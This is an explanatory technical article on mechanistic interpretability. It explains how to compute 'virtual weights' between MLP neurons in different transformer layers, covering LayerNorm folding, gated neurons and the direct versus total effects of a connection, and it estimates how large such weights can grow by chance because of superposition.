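# Connections between MLP neurons in different transformer layers, and the interference that obscures them

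## Background: how MLP neurons share the residual stream

Current large language models are transformers, neural networks that take a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. About two thirds of a transformer's parameters are in its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are layers of simple units called neurons, so much of what the network does depends on how the neurons in one layer affect those in later layers. No weight matrix connects these neurons directly. Every layer adds its output to a shared vector, the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it. Researchers therefore have to work out the strength of a connection between two neurons from what the first adds to the vector and what the second responds to. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover a trained network's algorithms from its parameters and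 activations.

### The residual stream

A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then goes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers work on each position separately. After the last block, a final matrix converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

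Each attention or MLP layer computes an output from the vector it receives and adds that output to the vector. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only route between layers. A layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by its input weights, and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

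Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. The stream's coordinate axes are not special, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. It therefore makes little sense to ask what the stream's 300th coordinate means, though one can ask what a direction means.

The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are MLP neurons reading from it and writing to it. The smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, has 512 stream dimensions and 12,288 MLP neurons across six layers. The version with 6.9 billion parameters has 4,096 dimensions and 524,288 neurons, according to the table of models in Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Both models have four neurons per stream dimension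 in each layer, which is typical. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers above.

### A single MLP neuron

Two vectors, a bias and a nonlinear function describe an MLP neuron completely. The read vector *r* holds its input weights. The neuron takes the dot product of *r* with the stream vector *x*, adds the bias *b*, and applies the nonlinearity σ to get a single number, its activation:

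a = σ(r · x + b)

The neuron then adds its write vector *w*, which holds its output weights, to the residual stream, scaled by its activation *a*. The simplest common nonlinearity is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Many transformers use the GELU, a smooth variant. The output of an MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' contributions, a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, and *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, writes it in this form.

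Gurnee and colleagues sketch how a neuron of this kind could store a fact. Suppose one direction in the stream represents the token "Eiffel" and another, at right angles to it, represents "Tower". Let the read vector be the sum of the two and the bias be −1. If both are present at strength 1, the input to the ReLU is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the neuron is active. If only one is present, the input is 0 and the neuron is inactive. The write vector could then be the direction for "is in Paris". This is a conceptual model, and nobody has claimed to have found that exact neuron, but it shows how the read vector determines when a neuron is active and the write vector determines what it adds to the stream.

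Many recent models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two read vectors, a gate vector and a linear input vector. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes how the neuron uses them. It takes the dot product of the residual stream with the gate vector, applies a nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by the dot product of the stream with the linear input vector. This second factor can be negative while the gate is open, so a gated neuron can either add its write vector to the stream or subtract it.

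Read and write vectors are in the same space, so we can compare them. Gerstner and Schütze compared them within individual neurons in 12 models. In the early-middle layers, the median neuron writes a direction somewhat similar to its own linear input vector, which strengthens what was already there. In the late layers, the median similarity is negative. Elhage and colleagues had already found neurons whose write vector points almost opposite to their read vector, and suggested that some of them clear space in a crowded residual stream. To study connections between layers, we compare one neuron's write vector with the read vector of a neuron in another layer.

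### Virtual weights

Because the residual stream is a sum, a layer that multiplies it by a matrix multiplies each term separately. One of those terms is the output of an earlier MLP layer, which is that layer's activations times its output weights. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the later layer's input weights by the earlier layer's output weights and called the product virtual weights. This matrix is not among the model's parameters, but the model behaves as if it connected the two layers directly, however many layers lie between them. For two MLP neurons, the virtual weight is a single number, the dot product of the earlier neuron's write vector and the later neuron's read vector.

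The definition is general and also covers attention layers, embeddings and the final scores. The 2021 paper contains little about MLPs. Its worked examples are transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, and it describes its lack of progress on MLP layers as a major weakness. Its supplementary notes mention virtual weights from one MLP layer to another as one case among several.

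Those notes also describe what such a weight leaves out. An attention head can move what a neuron wrote at one position to another, and that route has its own virtual weights, which include the head's matrices. A virtual weight also stops at the later neuron's input, before its nonlinearity, because weights can't be multiplied through a nonlinearity. Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it (layer normalisation). Elhage and colleagues set this aside on the grounds that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, up to a scale factor that varies with the input.

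Ten months earlier, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) had already multiplied weight matrices to link distant layers. In *Visualizing Weights*, they described these "expanded weights" for InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They multiplied the weights of successive layers, ignoring the nonlinearities in between or replacing them with the nearest linear operation. This let them skip bottleneck layers, which compress information into few channels and have single units that are hard to interpret, and look at the connection to the wider layer behind. For example, the expanded weights of a neuron that detects black and white at the centre of its field showed that it responds to an absence of colour there, one layer further back.

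They also gave a case where the method fails. Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. These neurons take input from two sets of detectors, one for each orientation, and fine texture in a given place excites one set and inhibits the other. The two effects cancel when the weights are multiplied together, so the expanded weights are close to zero even though the earlier neurons have a strong influence in both orientations. This problem doesn't affect the direct path between two transformer MLP neurons, because that path has no nonlinearity, but it does affect a path that passes through a third neuron.

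### Why read connections from the weights

The weights are fixed after training, so a virtual weight is the same for every text the model processes. Another approach is to run the model on a prompt, record the activations, and trace which neurons contributed to which, which describes the model's behavior on that prompt. If we ignore the rescaling, the earlier neuron adds its activation on a given input times the virtual weight to the later neuron's input.

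Evidence from one prompt may not hold for the next. Elhage and colleagues looked at attention patterns on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, but warned that a single text could not give much confidence about how the heads behave in general. They then tested their hypothesis on repeated sequences of random tokens. Voss and colleagues compare the weights to the instructions of a compiled program, and say the weights are ultimately what researchers have to understand. They add that neuroscientists work hard to map which neurons in a brain connect to which, and would greatly value knowing the strengths of those connections, which researchers already have for artificial networks.

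Still, most interpretability research depends on inputs. *Bilinear Decomposition*, by Oramas, Sharkey and colleagues, attributes this to nonlinearities. We can't know what a ReLU will return without giving it an input. A weight also doesn't show how often the earlier neuron is active, or whether it is ever active in a context where the later one could respond. A large weight from a neuron that never fires has no effect. Small weights can mislead too. Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head may have a weight of zero for some token because another head already performs that function. Gerstner and Schütze present their weights-only method as a complement to studying activations, which seems the right way to treat virtual weights too.

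### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A connection strength is of little use unless we know what it connects. Researchers would like to describe connections in terms of features, meaning properties of the input that the model represents, though the field has no agreed definition of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues use a working definition: an interpretable property that most humans would recognise, such as "this text is in French". In Pythia models, they found single neurons that are active almost only on French text. Holding one such neuron at zero raised the prediction error on French by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

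Most of this work assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) cites the arithmetic of word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if gender were a direction one could add and subtract.

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than that has to let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in a plane. Red, green and blue are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red at one third of full strength lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red with two thirds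 each of green and blue. If at most two of the colours are ever present together, each point stands for one colour. The model can then fit three colours into two dimensions, but it can't represent mixtures of all three, such as white or salmon.

Whether superposition helps depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how few are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all five were usually active, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it represented more than two at overlapping angles, which caused errors, some of which the ReLU filtered out. A purely linear version of the network never represented more than two features.

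A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. In an early layer of the smallest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that activates on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at those might have labelled it a detector of German. They also found three polysemantic neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security". No single one of them identifies the phrase, but their summed activation separates it almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

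If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. A layer with no more features than neurons can still have polysemantic neurons if its features lie along directions that mix several neurons.

### Storing features and computing them

Superposition occurs in two places, and the difference matters for connections between neurons. The residual stream only has to store features that earlier layers have computed, in fewer dimensions than there are features, so that later layers can recover them. Gurnee and colleagues call this representational superposition. Its errors come from interference between features, which for any two features is the dot product of their directions.

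An MLP layer may have fewer neurons than features it has to compute. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines this case as computing in superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues show how it can work in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). They consider a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of *m* yes-or-no features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Their construction instead assigns each neuron a random subset of the features and makes it active when at least two of them are present. The layer's output for a pair is then read by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features. As long as few features are active at once, the false positives average out, and the number of neurons needed grows only as about *m* to the power 2/3, up to logarithmic factors, even if the inputs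 are themselves in superposition. The proof applies to yes-or-no features and large *m*, and it shows that such a layer can exist but not that trained language models contain one.

Both kinds of crowding affect the virtual weight between two MLP neurons. When the residual stream has too few dimensions, one neuron's write vector and another's read vector will overlap to some degree, whether or not the model uses that overlap. When there are too few neurons, even a connection the model relies on may join two neurons that each have several unrelated functions, and we can't tell from the weight alone which function of the first neuron affects which function of the second.

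## Computing the weight between two neurons

To get the weight between two neurons, we start from the later neuron's pre-activation, the number that goes into its nonlinearity. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, a later neuron *j* has the pre-activation

zⱼ = rⱼ · x + bⱼ

where *x* is the residual stream just before the neuron's MLP layer. An earlier MLP layer's output, a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, is one of the terms in *x*, so that layer contributes

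a₁(rⱼ · w₁) + a₂(rⱼ · w₂) + …

to zⱼ. The factor next to aᵢ is the neuron-to-neuron weight, Vⱼᵢ = rⱼ · wᵢ. It is the amount by which zⱼ rises when the earlier neuron *i* activates one unit more strongly and the rest of the stream stays as it was.

A single matrix product gives all the weights between two layers. Let the rows of W_in be the later layer's read vectors and the columns of W_out the earlier layer's write vectors. Then

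V = W_in W_out

has one row for each later neuron and one column for each earlier neuron. Entry (*j*, *i*) is the sum of W_in[j, k] × W_out[k, i] over all stream dimensions *k*. A row lists everything one later neuron receives from the earlier layer, and a column lists everywhere one earlier neuron's output goes in the later layer.

OpenAI computed the weights between neurons in its 2019 language model GPT-2. The credits of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) mention an interface for viewing them. The code's README, copied on Ecosyste.ms, defines the weight as the product of the earlier neuron's output weights, a diagonal matrix of normalisation gains, and the later neuron's input weights.

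### A worked example

Take a stream with three dimensions. Two neurons in an earlier layer, A and B, have write vectors (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). Two neurons in a later layer, C and D, have read vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The four weights, with the cosine of the angle between the vectors in brackets, are:

| | from A (2, 0, 1) | from B (0, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| to C (1, 1, 0) | 2 (0.63) | 1 (0.50) |
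| to D (0, 1, 2) | 2 (0.40) | −1 (−0.32) |

Suppose A has activation 3 and B has activation 1. Together they add (6, 0, 3) + (0, 1, −1) = (6, 1, 2) to the stream. C's dot product with that vector is 7 and D's is 5. The weights give the same results without the stream, since 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 for C and 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 for D.

A has a weight of 2 to both later neurons, but the cosines are 0.63 and 0.40. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. D's read vector is less well aligned with A's write vector, but it is longer (√5 against √2), so the dot product is the same. The model uses the dot product. The cosine depends only on the vectors' directions, which makes it easier to compare with what random directions would give.

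Neither number is a complete measure of strength, because the scale of an activation is arbitrary. Suppose A is a ReLU neuron, and we double its read vector and bias and halve its write vector. Its activation doubles on every input, but it adds exactly the same vector to the stream as before. A's weights to C and D have still fallen from 2 to 1. We could do the same to D, which would double every weight into D. With a GELU, this rescaling preserves the neuron's output only approximately, because the curve near zero has a fixed width.

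Such rescaling does not change the cosine, but the cosine also leaves out real differences in length. Multiplying each weight by the earlier neuron's typical activation removes the ambiguity in that neuron's scale, but not in the later one's. Length alone is a poor guide to importance. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) expected neurons with large weights to be interesting, because training penalises large weights. Most of those they examined were fairly uninteresting and responded mainly to the marker at the beginning of a text.

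### Preparing the weights

In a real transformer, each MLP layer reads a normalised copy of the stream. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and adds a learned bias. *Further comments*, a set of notes from the interpretability library TransformerLens, warns that it is easy to forget this step and multiply the raw stream by W_in. The notes describe the result as a passable approximation, but most of LayerNorm is linear, so we can build that part into the weights exactly.

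We first multiply each coordinate of a read vector by the later layer's gain for that coordinate, so the neuron no longer needs a separate gain. These gains form the diagonal matrix in OpenAI's formula. If the gains in the example were (1, 1, 0.5), D's read vector would become (0, 1, 1). Its weight from A would fall from 2 to 1, and its weight from B would go from −1 to 0. Without the gains, we would have found a connection from B to D that the model doesn't have.

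The next step is to centre the write vectors. LayerNorm subtracts the mean every time a layer reads the stream, so no layer receives a component that is equal in all coordinates. We can remove that component by subtracting from each write vector the mean of its entries. B's write vector already has a mean of zero. A's becomes (1, −1, 0), and if all gains are 1, its weight to C changes from 2 to 0 and its weight to D from 2 to −1. These changes are large because centring removes one of only three dimensions in this example. In the smallest GPT-2 model it removes one of 768, so the correction is usually much smaller.

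Gurnee and colleagues also centre the read vectors in GPT-2, after folding in the gains. Once the write vectors are centred, this doesn't affect the dot products, but it changes the cosines because it changes the lengths of the read vectors. Centring a read vector before folding in the gain would remove the wrong component, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it applies the gain. The formula in OpenAI's README includes the gains but no centring.

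Many recent models use RMSNorm instead, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and doesn't subtract the mean. For these models we fold in the gains but don't subtract the means. The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* says to switch off both centring and bias folding for RMSNorm.

That leaves the division, which is the nonlinear part. Writing *s* for the standard deviation (or root mean square) of the stream at the current position, and using the prepared vectors and bias, the pre-activation is

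zⱼ = (rⱼ · x) / s + bⱼ

and neuron *i* contributes aᵢVⱼᵢ / s. Every contribution to the same layer at the same position has the same *s*, so their order stays the same. Between layers, *s* can differ a great deal. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the length of GPT-2 XL's stream grows exponentially across its 48 layers. It also cites a finding that MLP output weights grow with depth while input weights stay about the same size. A late neuron therefore tends to have larger raw weights than an early one, even if its contribution is no larger relative to the stream. We can either rank weights within one pair of layers at a time, or divide each by the later layer's average *s* over a sample of text. Ranking within a pair seems safer, since it keeps the weights independent of any choice of text.

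Treating *s* as a constant is still an approximation, because the earlier neuron's output is part of the stream and affects *s* too. If *x* is centred (for LayerNorm), the exact rate at which zⱼ changes with aᵢ is

[rⱼ · wᵢ − (rⱼ · x)(wᵢ · x) / |x|²] / s

The subtracted term is the part of the overlap that lies along *x*. It is subtracted because lengthening *x* without changing its direction has no effect after normalisation. The term is usually small in high dimensions, but it grows when a neuron's output makes up a large share of the stream. In that case, *further comments* also advises taking the scale into account.

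Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that seems to work almost entirely through *s*. It has a large write vector but very little direct effect on the scores of individual tokens. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the scale of the final LayerNorm rose sharply and predictions became less certain, while the ranking of tokens hardly changed. They measured this at the model's output, but the same arithmetic applies between MLP layers, so a neuron whose weight to a later neuron is zero can still shrink the later neuron's other inputs.

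V should exclude biases because they don't belong to any particular earlier neuron. Folding LayerNorm adds the dot product of the original read vector and the LayerNorm bias to the later neuron's own bias. The earlier layer may also have an output bias, which adds a constant vector to the stream. Both affect how much input the later neuron needs to activate. If C is a ReLU neuron with a bias of −5, A's activation has to exceed 2.5 before C responds to A alone. Gurnee and colleagues found large negative biases in most of the GPT-2 neurons that recur across models trained from different random starting points.

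### Two matrices for gated neurons

A gated neuron has a gate vector and a linear input vector, so two weights connect it to each earlier neuron. We fold the same normalisation gains into both sets of read vectors and compute

V_gate = W_gate W_out and V_lin = W_lin W_out

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses the same division into two "readers" and one "writer". Let *p* be the dot product with the gate vector and *q* the dot product with the linear input vector, so that the later neuron's activation is σ(p) × q. For a small increase in an earlier neuron's activation, and leaving out the scale *s*, the later neuron's activation changes at the rate

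σ′(p) × q × V_gate + σ(p) × V_lin

where σ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity. The effect of the gate weight depends on the size and sign of *q*, and the linear weight has almost no effect while the gate is closed. No fixed sum or product of the two weights can therefore replace the pair.

In the example, if C's read vector is the gate vector of a single ReLU-gated neuron and D's is its linear input vector, then A has a weight of 2 to both the gate and the linear input, while B has a weight of 1 to the gate and −1 to the linear input. When only B is active, at 1, the gate is 1 and the linear input is −1, so the neuron's activation is −1 and it subtracts its write vector from the stream. When only A is active, at 1, the activation is 2 × 2 = 4.

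A positive weight between two gated neurons doesn't by itself mean that one excites the other. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing both the linear input vector and the write vector of a gated neuron leaves its behaviour unchanged. Doing this to the earlier neuron reverses the sign of every weight from it, while doing it to the later neuron reverses the sign of its linear weights but not its gate weights.

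### The size of the computation

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, and a 768-dimensional residual stream. There are 66 ways to pair an earlier layer with a later one. Each pair of layers has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 weights between neurons, for a total of about 623 million. At four bytes each, these weights take up 2.5 gigabytes, and a modern GPU can calculate them in seconds.

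Storing these weights takes more memory for newer models. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), a paper on pruning and editing a small language model, uses a gated model with 28 layers, 8,960 neurons per layer and 1,536 stream dimensions. Its 378 layer pairs have about 30 billion weights to gate vectors and another 30 billion to linear input vectors. At two bytes each, these weights take up 121 gigabytes.

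We don't need to store all of these weights. Each matrix of weights between two layers in GPT-2 small has a rank of at most 768, because every entry goes through the same 768 dimensions. This limit also affects how large a connection can become by chance. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such matrices as two factors instead of multiplying them out. The factors for all of GPT-2 small contain 57 million numbers, less than a tenth of the 623 million entries in the full matrices. To find the strongest inputs to one neuron, we only need to multiply its read vector by each earlier layer's W_out and keep the largest entries.

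### Direct and total effects

A neuron-to-neuron weight measures how much the later neuron's input changes if nothing in between responds. This is the direct effect. The total effect also includes the responses of the components in between, so it can be quite different. Suppose a ReLU neuron E sits in a layer between A and C, with read vector (1, 0, 0), write vector (−1, 0, 0) and no bias. If A activates at 1, it adds (2, 0, 1) to the stream. E then activates at 2 and adds (−2, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 0, 1). A's direct weight to C is 2, but its total effect on C is zero. D still receives 2 because it doesn't read the coordinate that E cleared.

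GPT-2 small has ten MLP layers between its first and last. A signal can go through any combination of them, which gives 1,024 routes through MLP layers alone, only one of which is direct.

Attention heads add more routes between the two neurons. If W_OV is the matrix a head applies to the vectors it moves, the route through that head has weight rⱼ · (W_OV wᵢ), multiplied by how strongly the later position attends to the earlier one. Elhage and colleagues write the connection between two MLP layers as a direct term plus one such term for each head, or chain of heads, between them. V is only the direct term, so it omits all routes through heads, even when a head attends to its own position.

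A weight also has no effect while the earlier neuron is inactive. When several earlier neurons are active, their contributions add up in the later neuron's input but not necessarily in its output. Suppose neurons A and B each have an activation of 1 and contribute 2 and 1 to the input of C, a ReLU neuron with a bias of −2.5. Neither contribution would activate C alone, but together they give it an activation of 0.5, so it would make little sense to ask how much of that activation is due to A.

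Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive a general version of this for connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers. When two connections into the same component change slightly, the joint effect on the model's performance differs from the sum of the separate effects by a term that depends on both changes and on the curvature of everything downstream. They conclude that independent scores for each connection can't always capture its relevance, and this limitation also applies to V.

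### Hewitt's objection

John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that researchers make too much of the stream's additive structure. He accepts that the stream is the sum of all earlier outputs. But if we add a vector *v* to it at some layer, every later layer receives a different input and responds nonlinearly, so the final stream is not the old one plus *v*, or plus any simple function of *v*. He adds that we can also write a network without residual connections as a sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the others, so being able to write the stream as a sum guarantees very little.

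He is right about total effects, as neuron E shows, so we can't infer a large influence on the model's behaviour from a large weight alone. The direct weight measures something narrower. If we hold the other layers' outputs at their recorded values and raise aᵢ by 1, then rⱼ · x rises by exactly Vⱼᵢ, however nonlinear those layers are. His objection therefore doesn't apply when we use the weight to account for where a neuron's input came from.

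Hewitt also denies that MLP layers write linearly, even as a function of their own activations, because his formula has a normalisation step after the output weights. Many language models normalise only the MLP's input. *Weight Patching* (2026), a paper on locating behaviours in a model's parameters, gives the update for such a model. The MLP's output is added to the stream unchanged, so each neuron contributes exactly aᵢwᵢ. If a model also normalises the output, we have to fold the normalisation's gains into the write vectors and allow for a second scale that varies with the input.

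Hewitt blames the failure of linearity mostly on the MLP nonlinearity and normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* gives some evidence on which matters more. It tests attribution patching, a linear estimate of the effect of replacing an activation, on GPT-2 models with and without LayerNorm. The researchers expected the estimate to be more accurate without LayerNorm, but found no improvement, and concluded that nonlinearities in attention and the MLPs must be the main limit. Handling *s* more precisely is therefore unlikely to turn direct weights into good predictions of total effects. Hewitt does accept that added vectors often have orderly effects in practice, and wants researchers to judge each method by its results. For virtual weights, that means changing connections and measuring the effect on the model.

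### Mistakes and how to find them

The best check is to reconstruct a pre-activation. We run the model on some text and record the embedding, the attention outputs, the activations of all earlier MLP neurons, and *s*. We multiply each earlier neuron's activation by its weight in V and add the results. Then we add the later neuron's dot products with the embedding, the attention outputs and the earlier output biases, divide the total by *s*, and add the later neuron's own bias. The result should match the pre-activation the model computed, up to rounding error. This checks only the arithmetic, not whether a connection matters.

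| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the matrices in the wrong order | For GPT-2 small, the result is 768 × 768 instead of 3,072 × 3,072 |
| Swapping the earlier and later layers | The matrix has the right shape, but changing the supposed source neuron has no effect on its target |
| Leaving out the gains, or applying them twice to weights that already include them | The reconstruction fails by amounts that differ from neuron to neuron |
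| Centring the weights of an RMSNorm model | The model's own predictions change after the preparation |
| Comparing raw weights across all layers | Neurons in late layers crowd the top of the list |
| Using only one matrix for a gated neuron | One of its two inputs is correct, but its activation is unpredictable |
| Reading a weight as a total effect | Ablating the earlier neuron changes the later one by a different amount, or not at all |

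Checking a matrix's shape won't always reveal that matrices were multiplied in the wrong order. Elhage and colleagues published a correction after their software rearranged a product of matrices to save time. This rearrangement preserves the eigenvalues but not the norm, which they were computing. The output was a single number for each pair of attention heads, so its shape didn't reveal the error, and one diagram missed some of the connections between heads. Comparing the fast method with direct multiplication on small random matrices would have revealed the problem.

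Small mismatches in the reconstruction can have a harmless cause, such as a different implementation of GELU. According to OpenAI's README, on Ecosyste.ms, the team used a faster version of GELU than the original GPT-2 did. In GPT-2 small, this changed the activations by a median of 0.009, and by 0.17 at the 99.9th percentile. The recorded activations and the pre-activation should therefore come from the same run of the same implementation.

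## How large a connection arises by chance

If we compute V for two layers of a language model, almost no entry will be exactly zero. A weight is zero only if the write vector and the read vector are at right angles. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each layer has 3,072 read vectors. Unless the read vectors have an unusual arrangement, any 768 of them span the stream, so a non-zero write vector can be at right angles to at most 767 of them. A neuron therefore has non-zero weights to at least 2,305 neurons in a later layer, whether or not those weights serve a function in the model. Before we interpret a weight, we need to know how large it could be by chance.

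### Three connections in two dimensions

Suppose three earlier neurons have write vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each has a partner in a later layer whose read vector equals its write vector, and each later neuron is supposed to respond only to its partner. The three intended weights are 1. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so the six unintended weights are all −0.5.

If only the first neuron is active, with activation *a*, the three later neurons receive *a*, −*a*/2 and −*a*/2. A ReLU without a bias turns the two negative inputs into zeros, so the unintended weights have no effect on the later neurons' activations, despite being half as large as the intended ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works perfectly at any activation strength.

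This changes when several neurons are active together. With two of them at 1, the later neurons receive 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the correct two respond, but at half strength. With all three at 1, the inputs cancel, as equal amounts of the three colours did earlier, and no later neuron responds.

The ReLU removes these unintended inputs only because they are negative. A negative bias can also remove small positive ones, and Elhage and colleagues give this as one reason the bias in their toy model matters. But it also weakens the intended inputs. A bias of −0.2 removes unintended inputs of up to 0.2 and reduces an intended input of 1 to 0.8.

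### What random directions would give

The simplest baseline assumes that read and write vectors point in random directions. If we scale both vectors to length 1 and rotate the space so that the read vector lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the write vector. The squares of the write vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1 and have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.

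The distribution of random cosines is close to a normal curve. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that it becomes normal as the dimension grows, and finds that it is already very close to normal at five dimensions. In GPT-2 small, about 95% of random cosines would be between −0.07 and 0.07.

But two layers have 9.4 million weights between them, so even rare values occur often. If all directions were random, about 52,000 cosines would be beyond ±0.1 and about 280 beyond ±0.15. Cai and colleagues show that among *m* random vectors in *d* dimensions, *d* times the squared cosine of the closest pair is about 4 log *m* − log log *m*, plus a random term that doesn't grow with *m*. For 4,345 vectors, which form as many pairs as there are weights between two layers of GPT-2 small, this gives a largest cosine of about 0.19. Across all 623 million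 such weights in the model, the largest would be about 0.22.

The same arithmetic gives very different thresholds for other models:

| Model | Stream dimensions | Neurons per layer | Standard deviation of a random cosine | Largest between two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Pythia | 512 | 2,048 | 0.044 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 3,072 | 0.036 | 0.19 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 16,384 | 0.016 | 0.09 |

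A cosine of 0.15 would be unremarkable in the smallest Pythia model, but random directions would almost never produce it in the largest of the three. In the previous section's three-dimensional example, the standard deviation is 0.58, so even the cosine of 0.63 between A and C could easily arise by chance.

The raw weight between a given pair has a standard deviation of |r||w|/√d, where |r| and |w| are the lengths of the two vectors, so two long vectors can have a large weight by chance. Dividing the weight by its standard deviation gives the cosine times √d, which is how many standard deviations the weight is from zero. This makes models of different widths easier to compare, but we still have to allow for the number of pairs.

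### Many small weights at once

A weight of 0.036 is small compared with an intended weight of 1, but a later neuron receives input from every active neuron. If 300 unrelated earlier neurons are each active at 1, their contributions have random signs and partly cancel. Their variances add, so the total has a standard deviation of √(300/768), or about 0.63.

Suppose the later neurons have a threshold of 0.5, halfway between no input and the intended input of 1. Noise of this size would push about a fifth of them over the threshold, or about 650 of 3,072. With only 30 active neurons, the noise falls to 0.2, and about 18 later neurons would cross the threshold by chance. Reducing that number to about one would require no more than roughly 16 neurons to be active at a time.

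Real activations are not all 1, so we replace the number of active neurons with the sum of their squared activations. MLP neurons in GPT-2 are active about 20% of the time, which would be about 600 neurons in each layer of the small model, and the last MLP layer receives input from eleven earlier ones. Some of the noise is the same for every input, so the later neuron's bias can cancel it. If each of 3,072 neurons is independently active about 10% of the time, so that about 300 are active on average, subtracting this constant part only lowers the noise from 0.63 to 0.59.

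The calculation also depends on the contributions being independent. If all 300 overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to almost 11. Training could also give neurons that are often active together overlaps that cancel or are close to zero. The random figure is therefore an estimate for a model whose training has made the sum neither larger nor smaller.

### How far training could lower it

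A model cannot always eliminate this interference by choosing its directions carefully. Suppose *n* earlier neurons each have their own partner in a later layer, with a weight of 1 between partners. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a short proof that the other weights cannot all be zero if *n* is greater than *d*, even if the read vectors can differ from the write vectors.

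The matrix V goes through *d* stream dimensions, so it has at most *d* non-zero singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. Its trace, the sum of the *n* intended weights, is *n*, and the trace of a matrix can't exceed the sum of its singular values. The square of that sum is at most *d* times the sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all squared entries in V. This gives

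n² ≤ d × (sum of all squared weights)

The intended weights account for *n* of that sum, so the squares of the unintended weights add up to at least n²/d − n. There are n(n − 1) unintended weights, so their root mean square is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

This lower bound is exactly 0.5 for three neurons in a plane, so no arrangement can do better than the one with 120-degree angles. The bound is 0.031 for 3,072 neurons in 768 dimensions. Random directions give 0.036, so even the best possible arrangement would lower the typical unintended weight by only 13%.

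With more layers, the minimum is even closer to the random value. Elhage and colleagues counted 100 neurons per stream dimension on each side of the middle of a 50-layer transformer. At that ratio, the minimum would be 0.995/√d, half a percent below the random value.

Random directions can also come close to this minimum, so typical interference near it is not evidence that a model has learned an efficient arrangement. When Borobia and colleagues gave random directions the best linear readers they allow, the mean squared interference was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum. In 40 released matrices, most of them from sparse autoencoders (networks that split a model's activations into feature directions), it was between 1.0055 and 1.2018 times the minimum, and always higher than for random directions in a matrix of the same shape. According to the paper's abstract, 16 of the 40 are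 MLP output matrices, but its introduction describes all 40 as sparse autoencoders, so it isn't clear how far the result applies to neurons' write vectors.

Autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a model gave values of 1.0038 to 1.0065, close to the minimum. The excess therefore seems to come from what the model learned.

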